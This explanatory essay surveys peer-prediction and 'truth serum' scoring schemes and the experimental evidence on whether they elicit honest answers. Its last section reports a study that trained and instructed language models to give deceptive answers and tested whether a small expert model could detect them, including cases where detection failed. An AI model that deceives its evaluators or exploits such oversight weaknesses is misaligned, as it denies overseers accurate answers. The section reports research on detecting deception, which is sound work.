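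These results assume that people answer each question separately. Someone who can see the whole batch might let her answer to one question depend on her answers to the others. For example, a student grading five essays may not want to fail all of them. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, showed that if everyone else treats each question alike, no plan for the whole batch lets an expert expect to earn more under the determinant mechanism than she would by being honest.

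The guarantee fails if her colleagues also plan across the batch. In Frongillo's example, two people always privately agree, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Each earns 1/4 on average if both are honest, but 1 every time if both ignore the questions and answer "yes, no, yes, no". The mechanism makes uninformative answers worthless, as intended, only if people can't agree on a pattern. An organiser could make this harder by giving each expert the questions in a different random order.

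### Experts who don't simply maximise expected pay

Under most of these schemes, honesty earns the highest score on average, but an expert may not care about the average score. Zhang and colleagues give the example of student graders who care about their final letter grade rather than their exact score. An expert might similarly need to reach a certain score to be reappointed.

The peer truth serum pays for matching a peer's answer, and the payment is $1 divided by that answer's overall frequency. In the rescue fund example, matching on "no" pays $4 and matching on "yes" pays $1.33. Honest economists earn an average of $1.12 per question, compared with $1 for those who always say "no". But an honest economist has only an 8.5% chance of earning $4 on any one question, while one who always says "no" has a 25% chance. An economist who needs a $4 payment to keep her job therefore does better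 by always saying "no".

Zhang and colleagues looked for schemes in which honesty gives an expert the best chance of reaching any given score. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one. One solution is a lottery like ELF, in which a higher score brings a better chance of winning a single prize. Miller and colleagues had already suggested this for people who dislike risk. The luck involved makes good work harder to tell from bad. Dividing the questions into groups, holding a lottery for each and averaging the results makes the two somewhat easier to tell apart.

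They also propose a new scheme for yes-or-no questions, called enforced agreement. The organiser decides in advance how many answers should be "yes". If he chooses 50 out of 100 and an expert says "yes" 70 times, a computer changes 20 of those answers to "no" at random before comparing her answers with a colleague's. She therefore gains nothing by saying "yes" more often because it is the popular answer. In simulations, this scheme usually distinguished careful from careless work better than the others that gave the same guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover questions with more than two possible answers.

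Ranking may be easier. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), experts rank several items and earn more for each pair that a colleague ranks in the same order. Ranking five banks by risk, for example, involves ten pairs. Paying for agreement usually encourages people to hide minority opinions, but here honesty gives an expert the best chance of reaching any given score, even if she knows far more than a ranking can express.

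The result depends on two main assumptions. Before seeing private evidence, no one has reason to rank one item above another, and each expert's evidence is more likely to rank two items correctly than incorrectly. An expert who thinks bank A is riskier than bank B should then expect her colleague to agree.

The first assumption would often fail for a finance ministry. If the published accounts make bank A look safer than bank B, an expert with private evidence against A should still expect her colleagues to rank A as safer, and she would earn more by doing the same. Chen and colleagues also have to assume that experts can't coordinate on an order unrelated to safety, such as ranking the banks alphabetically, which would make them agree perfectly.

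### Schemes for probability forecasts

Many experts hold a probability rather than a yes-or-no opinion. Proxy scoring, which Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues developed in 2017, applies an ordinary score to these probabilities but replaces the unknown outcome with an estimate of it, such as an adjusted average of other people's forecasts. With a squared-error score, an expert does best to report her own belief only if she thinks the proxy will be right on average, which is also a weakness of reciprocal scoring.

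Surrogate scoring, introduced by Liu, Wang and Chen in 2020, corrects for the errors in other people's answers. Suppose the ministry asks an expert whether a fund would have saved a certain bank, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it would have. The ministry knows that her colleague's yes-or-no answer is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. The chance that he says "yes" is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%, so if the ministry scored her as though his answer were the truth, she would report 38%.

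To prevent this, the ministry adjusts her loss. Write L₁ for the Brier loss she would have if the true answer were "yes", and L₀ for the loss if it were "no". Her adjusted loss is

(0.8 × L₁ − 0.2 × L₀) / 0.6 if her colleague says "yes"

(0.8 × L₀ − 0.2 × L₁) / 0.6 if he says "no"

If she reports 30%, these come to 0.62 and −0.04. When the true answer is "yes", she has the first loss 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. Her average loss is then 0.49, the same as her Brier loss would have been if the ministry had known the answer. Her average loss also matches the Brier loss when the answer is "no", so 30% is her best report.

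The ministry can estimate the error rates without knowing the true answers, by measuring how often pairs and trios of experts agree across many similar questions. But this assumes that the experts' errors are independent, which is unlikely if they have all read the same accounts. Suppose the accounts are misleading on this question, and the expert is certain they will lead her colleague to say "no". Her loss will be (0.8 × L₀ − 0.2 × L₁) / 0.6, which is lowest if she reports 0%. A payment for matching the consensus would have moved her report less than this.

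In *Collective Revelation*, Goel, Reeves and Pennock (2009) try to recover the evidence behind each forecast. They ask an expert for her estimate and how she would revise it after some imaginary new evidence. Suppose Anna and Beth both estimate that 30% of small banks fail within a decade. The organiser asks what their estimates would be if the next ten banks all failed. Anna says 65% and Beth says 36%, which suggests that Beth has much more evidence.

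If both started out thinking every failure rate was equally likely, the organiser can work out that Anna has seen 2 failures among 8 banks and Beth 29 among 98. He can then pool the evidence and score each woman's implied forecast of what the other has seen. Honesty is an equilibrium when there are at least three experts. The organiser has to know the experts' common prior, and their evidence must be independent. Goel and colleagues call independence by far their most stringent assumption. If Anna and Beth had observed some of the same banks, the organiser would count those banks twice.

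### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen proposed a prediction market that works without anyone learning the outcome. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Evidence Markets*. Traders arrive one at a time and revise the market's forecast, and after each revision there is a fixed chance that the market closes. The organiser then scores earlier traders against the last forecast instead of the outcome. The last trader has seen all the previous forecasts, so her forecast should contain the most information.

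Suppose the panel member raises the forecast from 10% to 30%, and the market uses a logarithmic score. If the final forecast is f, she gains

f × log(0.3/0.1) + (1 − f) × log(0.7/0.9)

This is 0.15 if f is 30% and −0.12 if it returns to 10%. She breaks even at about 19%.

If later traders are honest and interpret her forecast correctly, they will use what it reveals. They may also learn things she doesn't know, but she has no reason to expect these to move the forecast up rather than down. She should therefore expect the final forecast to be 30% on average, which makes 30% her best report. This is an advantage over reciprocal scoring, in which the other team may never learn what she knows.

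The argument depends on other traders believing her. If she expects them to dismiss her forecast as a mistake and return it to 10%, she loses money by being honest. If all the traders expect the others to leave the forecast at 10%, none of them has a reason to change it.

An evidence market rewards evidence as well as forecasts. Traders can submit either or both, and the market can settle once it has collected a set number of pieces of evidence. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, traders forecast which of two AI models is better at a task, and each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. The market chooses the winner at random, with odds that favour the model that answers more questions correctly. Under one setting, a model that gets 70% right has an 88% chance of winning against one that gets 50% right.

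A trader could try to influence the result by submitting only the questions that favour her bet. Hossain and colleagues show that the organiser can keep the gain from this small, so she can never do much better than by submitting all her evidence and reporting what she believes. The method suits test questions, which all count equally, better than a banking panel, where one auditor's discovery of fraud may matter more than fifty reassuring newspaper articles.

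Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, argue that honest probabilities are not enough for complex questions. In their example, a hypothesis and two rival explanations are equally likely. One expert privately knows that the first rival is false, and another knows that the second is. Both honestly report that the hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, although together they could prove it.

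Publishing their answers and asking again may not help. If each assumes the other has ruled out the same rival, both will stay at 50%. If each assumes the other has ruled out a different one, both will reach 100%. If they are unsure how much their evidence overlaps, they could settle on about 69%.

Osipov and Osipov therefore combine a play-money market with a chat. When trading ends, the organiser settles the bets by a random draw, with odds equal to the final price. If the price is 70%, there is a 70% chance that the organiser will treat the hypothesis as true. Participants then receive real rewards in proportion to their play money. An expert with good evidence can buy shares, post the evidence and profit as the price rises. In one equilibrium, everyone shares what they know and trades as though the truth would settle the market. But the final price sets the odds even when it is wrong,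 so a persuasive bad argument can be just as profitable.

### When everyone sees the same irrelevant cue

All these schemes rely on a relationship between people's reports, and on the assumption that it comes from the evidence the organiser wants, but it could come from something else. Frongillo and colleagues mention graders who base their marks on the first word of each essay, and who would therefore agree perfectly without reading the rest.

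Suppose a newspaper columnist praises rescue funds in half the countries on the ministry's list, for no good reason. If the economists all repeat the columnist's opinions, they agree 100% of the time about the same country and 50% of the time about different ones. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, each earns 50 cents per question, compared with 4.5 cents for answering honestly. Under the determinant mechanism, copying the columnist raises the average payment from about 0.002 to 0.25. Subtracting agreement across questions removes the reward for always giving the same answer, but not the reward for following a cue that varies from question to question.

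This can happen without the economists conspiring. Suppose most of them sincerely accept the columnist's opinions, so that a colleague's honest answer matches the column 80% of the time. One economist has studied the funds carefully and thinks the column is often wrong. Her conclusions match her colleague's answers only 60% of the time. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, she earns 10 cents per question by reporting what she believes and 30 cents by repeating the column.

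Miller and colleagues recognised this problem in their original proposal. They compare it to the case of a "Yes Man", an employee who has his own opinion of a plan and an impression of what his boss will think. No scoring rule based on the boss's opinion can isolate the employee's own. They suggest asking about each relevant consideration separately. For example, an economist on a panel that includes computer scientists could judge a proposal once from each discipline's point of view.

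This helps only if the organiser can list everything that might predict a colleague's answer. The ministry could ask the economists what they thought of the newspaper column, but it would have to know that the column mattered.

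## Do truth serums work when people use them?

Truth serums are hard to test because people would use them on questions where nobody can check the answers. To test them, experimenters need questions on which they can detect lying, at least on average. They have mostly asked members of the public about invented names, coin flips and donations, and seldom asked experts for professional opinions. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes in 2024 and called the evidence that they make people more truthful "limited and generally weak".

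If people answer more honestly under a truth serum, the reason may be that the payments reward honesty. But organisers usually also tell participants that honest answers earn more, and people may act on this whether or not it is true. Having to predict other people's answers could also make participants think harder about their own.

### Claiming to recognise things that don't exist

Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms, from historical figures to scientific concepts, they recognised. In fact, 24 of the items were made up. People in the serum group read that a method published by an MIT professor in the journal *Science* gave honest answers higher scores on average, and that the top-scoring third would each win $25. In the comparison group, a random third won $25. Some people in both groups also earned ten cents for every item they said they recognised, which gave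 them a reason to lie.

A second experiment had 117 students, 60 items and a larger bonus of 25 cents per item. After every answer, the students saw what they had earned. The table gives the share of invented items that people said they recognised.

| Payment | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither serum nor bonus | 20% | 24% |
| Bonus for each item recognised | 42% | 55% |
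| Serum | 14% | 13% |
| Serum and bonus | 14% | 16% |

The serum reduced false claims even when nobody had a financial reason to exaggerate, and it removed nearly all the effect of the bonus. Without the bonus, the serum had little effect on how often people said they recognised real items, so they had not simply become reluctant to say yes. Some of the remaining false claims were probably honest mistakes. In the second experiment, 54% of people given the serum but no bonus said they recognised "interjunction", an invented grammatical term that looks like "interjection".

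Truth-serum scores would not have rewarded honesty in every group. In the first experiment, people who were offered the bonus but not the serum exaggerated more than they expected one another to. Weaver and Prelec calculated that claiming to recognise an invented item would have scored 0.23 on average in this group, compared with 0.08 for admitting they didn't recognise it.

Weaver and Prelec also compared the serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. All 70 participants earned 15 cents for each item they said they recognised. Those who had signed the oath claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% under the serum. Since every participant had either the oath or the serum, the experiment can't show whether the oath reduced false claims.

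### The payment or the promise?

Making predictions can't explain the main results, because the comparison groups made predictions too. But people in the serum group spent about 14% longer on the first survey, so the payments or the promise may have made them more careful.

To test the payments without the promise, Weaver and Prelec gave the second survey to another 27 people and told them only that their earnings would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants. These people made no predictions, but they saw their earnings after each item. Overall, they claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% in the earlier comparison group and 13% under the full serum. They improved during the survey, and in the last quarter they made significantly fewer false claims than the comparison group.

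This suggests that people can learn from the payments alone. But these participants had 60 similar items to learn from, and their payments were based on the scores of an earlier group that was already fairly honest. An economist who answers a single question about a rescue fund has no chance to learn this way.

Most other experiments have tested the effect of telling participants that honest answers will score best, more than the effect of the payments themselves. The organisers did not explain how the scores worked. Lehmann calls this approach the "intimidation method" and points out that it could work even if nobody calculated a score. Lehmann judges that it makes answers slightly but consistently more accurate.

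*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) reported much larger tests on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. The researchers asked 3,854 people to flip a coin five times and report the results, and paid them a cent for each head. If everyone had been honest, about 50% of the reported flips would have been tails. The comparison group reported 43% tails. The figure was 47% among people who had read that an algorithm would measure their honesty and that the top-scoring third would win 50 cents. Raising the comparison group's pay to match did not make people more honest.

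The serum's scoring formula can hardly explain this improvement. People can't infer from their own coin flip how other people's coins landed, so the scores give them no more reason to say "tails" after flipping tails than after flipping heads. In a similar experiment with dice, some people could also see the current score for each possible answer. The rolls they reported did not differ significantly from those of people who had read only the promise. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the promise may work through the threat of an algorithm that measures honesty, and that "the threat of an angry god" might work just as well.

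Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to separate the parts of the treatment. Schoenegger had earlier found that the serum changed people's answers to four of seven philosophical questions, on subjects such as free will and the morality of torture. The new study put the same questions to 706 people in the UK, following a plan that the two researchers had registered in advance. They randomly divided the participants into four groups:

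- The serum group read the usual promise and predicted other people's answers alongside their own.
- The prediction group made the same predictions for a flat fee.
- The bonus group could win as much as the serum group, but for answers of high "quality".
- The control group received a flat fee.

(The bonus and control groups also made predictions, but only after they had answered all seven questions.)

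The serum group's answers did not differ significantly from the control group's on any question, although one difference fell just short of significance. The prediction group differed significantly from the control group on one question, which is weak evidence that making predictions changes people's answers. That result is doubtful because the test did not account for chance variation in the control group's answers. When Schoenegger and Verheyen used tests that accounted for chance variation in both groups being compared, they found no significant differences between any of the four groups.

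The study could have missed very small effects. Its participants were also anonymous strangers who had little reason to lie on the questions they were asked. Lehmann describes a similar result by Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022), who found that the serum did not change people's answers about their health, well-being and language skills. But it made them slightly less likely to accept an answer the researchers had preselected. The promise seems to help mainly when people would otherwise be careless or have a reason to exaggerate.

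A test of a Bayesian market, in which people bet on how others will answer, offers better evidence for the payments themselves. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee asked people to guess which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one. Participants could do an extra, unpaid task to draw a marble from the true box, which helped them guess. The researchers explained the payments in full and did not say that honesty was the best strategy. People in the market did the extra task more often than people with a flat fee, though less often than people who earned money for guessing correctly. Lehmann worked out from the results that the extra effort made guesses more accurate. The payments evidently gave people a reason to gather evidence, but this experiment doesn't show that they would also help people voice an unpopular opinion.

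### Confessions and good intentions

One well-known study used a truth serum with experts, but asked about their own conduct. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices with Incentives for Truth Telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed more than 2,000 American psychologists about ten dubious practices. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers donated to charity on the participants' behalf instead of paying them. They told some psychologists that truthful answers would earn larger donations under the serum.

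Admissions rose for most of the practices. The share of psychologists who admitted to stopping data collection early because they already had the result they wanted rose from about 16% to 23%, and the share who admitted to falsifying data from 0.6% to 1.7%. For other practices, such as failing to report all of a study's conditions, the promise made almost no difference.

The extra admissions were probably honest, since few people would confess to a fraud they hadn't committed. But Lehmann points out a contradiction in the method. In theory, the method rewards honesty only if everyone else is honest too, yet the researchers asked what share of offenders would admit to each practice because they expected some to lie. The promise to the psychologists that honesty would be rewarded may therefore have been false.

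People also tend to overstate their generosity when no money is at stake. Weaver and Prelec asked 114 people to vote on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to a government arts agency. When the vote was binding, 44% were in favour, compared with 76% when it was hypothetical. When it was hypothetical but people would earn a serum score, 47% were in favour, close to the binding result. These percentages are imprecise because the groups averaged fewer than 30 people.

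Barrage and Lee (2010) found a smaller effect in a similar experiment with students. Averaged over two causes, 40% voted for a donation when it was real, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when it was hypothetical and the serum was used. The serum worked no better than warning students that people exaggerate in hypothetical votes, and it affected only women and students new to such experiments.

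### When people learn the game

Peer prediction has done worse in a setting where people could learn how it paid. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014), who had people on Mechanical Turk play a simple version of it over many rounds. In each round, a player received one of two private signals and reported one of two answers. The researchers showed players exactly what each combination of answers would pay. Players soon began to ignore their signals when choosing answers, because this paid more than honesty. People who received a fixed amount reported their signals more honestly than those paid through peer prediction.

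The experiment made collusion unusually easy. Players had many rounds to find a profitable pattern, and with only four possible outcomes they could quickly see which paid most. Answering honestly also took no effort, which favoured the fixed payment. A panel that meets once to answer a hard question would have less chance to collude, but a standing committee that answers similar questions every month might learn to collude as these players did.

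Two tests of the peer truth serum, which gives a larger reward for matching a colleague on a rare answer, had better results. Radanovic and colleagues (2016) used it to reward students for grading one another's work, and Timko and colleagues (2023) used it in a survey of online workers. According to Lehmann, both found small but significant improvements in answer quality. The participants had learned the scheme's basic features, but it isn't clear how well they understood it.

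Understanding was also a problem in a test of choice-matching, which rewards people based on how others who gave the same answer respond to a second question. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2022) asked residents of Warsaw what they would pay for new solar panels, and how much of a 1,000-zloty budget they wanted to spend on reforestation. The donation to reforestation would depend partly on the wishes of people who had named a similar price for the panels. For this to encourage honesty, residents had to believe that people who would pay more for solar panels also wanted to spend more on reforestation. Only 54% believed this, and 25% believed the opposite. The scheme led residents to name higher prices and to report understanding the survey less well, but it is unknown whether the higher prices were more honest.

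Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) tested a prediction market that settled at its own closing price. People traded on the share of black balls in an urn after each saw some draws from it. Their forecasts were as accurate as those from a market that settled on the true share. But many participants failed a comprehension check and may have traded as though the true share would settle their market too. In a smaller experiment with 78 participants (Slamka et al., 2012), markets of this kind did slightly worse than an ordinary one.

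### Experts who disagree with the consensus

None of these experiments identified experts who knowingly disagreed with their field's consensus and tested whether the payments made them say so. The psychologists in the survey by John and colleagues reported their own behaviour. In theory, the serum will not work on an expert who knows that nobody else shares her view, but no experiment in Lehmann's review tested this.

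Zhou and colleagues (2019) studied a problem closer to the ministry's when they used the serum to score experts' long-term forecasts of energy prices. Lehmann found that experts who predicted that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11% to 25%, or by more than 50%, received high scores, but those who predicted a rise of 26% to 50% received negative ones. An expert who expected a 30% rise would therefore have scored better by predicting 20% or 60%.

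Researchers often test new schemes on old forecasting data instead, as they did with WOMAC. Lehmann objects that such tests can't show whether a scheme makes anyone honest, because the forecasters had usually earned rewards for accuracy.

### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, assumed that people answered honestly and instead used the serum's two questions to try to identify the correct answer. Their "surprisingly popular" rule selects the answer whose actual share most exceeds the share people predicted.

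Their best-known example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say "yes" because Philadelphia is larger and more famous. If 65% say "yes" and 35% say "no", a majority vote gives the wrong answer.

Suppose also that everyone understands how opinion would divide in each case: 90% would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% would if it weren't. Before searching their memories, they consider the two cases equally likely. By Bayes' rule, someone who then leans towards "yes" is 58% sure that Philadelphia is the capital, and predicts that 80% of people will say "yes". Someone who leans towards "no" is 78% sure that it isn't, and predicts 71%. The average prediction is

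0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 71% = 77%

Only 65% actually say "yes", so "no" is more common than predicted, and the rule correctly chooses it.

The rule works in this example because nobody is certain of the answer, so every prediction falls between 65% and 90%. If Philadelphia isn't the capital, the share who say "yes" will be 65%, which is below every prediction. If it is, the share will be 90%, which is above every prediction.

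Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions, and the prices of artworks. It made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting and about 24% fewer than a vote weighted by people's confidence. Lehmann considers these comparisons undemanding, because forecasters normally combine probabilities instead of counting votes. Even the average of the participants' answers was not much better than chance on any dataset.

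Later results have been weaker. Wilkening and colleagues (2022) reproduced the original findings, but in their own study the rule did not significantly improve on majority voting or confidence weighting. Lee and colleagues (2018) used it to predict American football games. Even when they counted only fans who described themselves as extremely knowledgeable, it did slightly worse than media experts. (The paper originally reported that it did slightly better, but they corrected this.) Rutchick and colleagues (2020) repeated the football study and ran two others, and found that the rule did no better than simpler methods.

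This isn't surprising, because the rule works by finding people who know something the majority doesn't, such as the capital of Pennsylvania. Nobody knows the score of next Sunday's game, and the participants in Rutchick's studies did barely better than chance, so there was little knowledge to find.

Palley and Soll's related method, which uses people's predictions of the average to correct for shared information, also did best under artificial conditions. It clearly improved estimates of a coin's bias when the experimenters controlled what everyone had seen, but it reduced errors in forecasts of college basketball games by only about 1%. Results were more favourable in an American election poll by Olsson and colleagues (2021), where forecasts weighted by the serum had the lowest error more often than the alternatives did.

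The rule can select a lone dissenter's answer. Suppose nine of a panel's ten members say that a bank will survive and expect everyone to agree. The tenth has talked to a former auditor, says that the bank will fail, and expects to be alone. The average predicted share for "fail" is 1% and the actual share is 10%, so the rule selects "fail". It would select the same answer if she had no good reason for her view, so the organiser would still have to find out why she disagreed.

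### Finding good forecasters before the results are in

An organiser can also use other people's answers to decide whom to consult. Forecasters' past accuracy is a good guide to their skill, but on long-term questions it may take years to measure. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, compared quicker methods. One uses proxy scoring to measure the squared distance between a person's forecasts and the crowd's consensus.

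In a study of 175 forecasters and 11 events, people whose forecasts were further from the consensus tended to be less accurate. The correlation between distance and error was 0.66 when both were measured on the same questions, and 0.44 when they were measured on different questions. At 0.44, distance explained about a fifth of the variation in accuracy. In studies that scored probability forecasts, the correlation between forecasters' accuracy on one set of questions and their accuracy on another ranged from 0.36 to 0.75. Scores on intelligence and reasoning tests generally had weaker correlations with accuracy, from about 0.1 to 0.3.

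How people revise their forecasts can be just as informative. In one study, people who revised in small steps tended to be more accurate than those who made large jumps, with a correlation of 0.45 across separate sets of questions.

Distance from the consensus was slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than excellent ones. Careless forecasters are often far from the consensus, but so are those with valuable private evidence, such as the panel member who had talked to the former auditor. Forecasters who know that the organiser will judge them by this distance also have a reason to copy the consensus.

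The method may be more useful when combined with a track record. Lehmann describes a scheme by Atanasov and colleagues (2023) that scores forecasts against known outcomes, or against the consensus if the outcome is unknown. In data from two past tournaments, these combined scores predicted forecasters' final accuracy better than their track records alone, especially early on, when few questions had been resolved.

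None of these measures requires people to predict one another's answers. Atanasov and Himmelstein did not analyse such explicit predictions, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament left open whether people who predict their colleagues well also predict events better.

### Scoring language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem when evaluators can't check a model's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to this problem. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model is to give a particular answer, before and after seeing a second model's answer to the same question. The second model scores well if its answer raises that probability. For example, if the probability doubles from 10% to 20%, the score is log 2. The expert doesn't need to know the right answer.

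Qiu, Carroll and Allen first trained a language model to give deceptive answers. The model had 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert model with only 135 million parameters. The model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, but it recovered less when the training relied on grades from another language model, even one with 7 billion parameters.

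The method also distinguished honest from deceptive models, which the researchers had mostly produced by instructing copies of the same model to behave differently. Language models that graded the answers directly did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the other models' answers because it can't work out the answer itself.

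The method was less reliable when deception was common. In one test with four participants and an expert of similar size, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive. The method worked better with a much smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. The scores' correlation with accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with less accurate answers.
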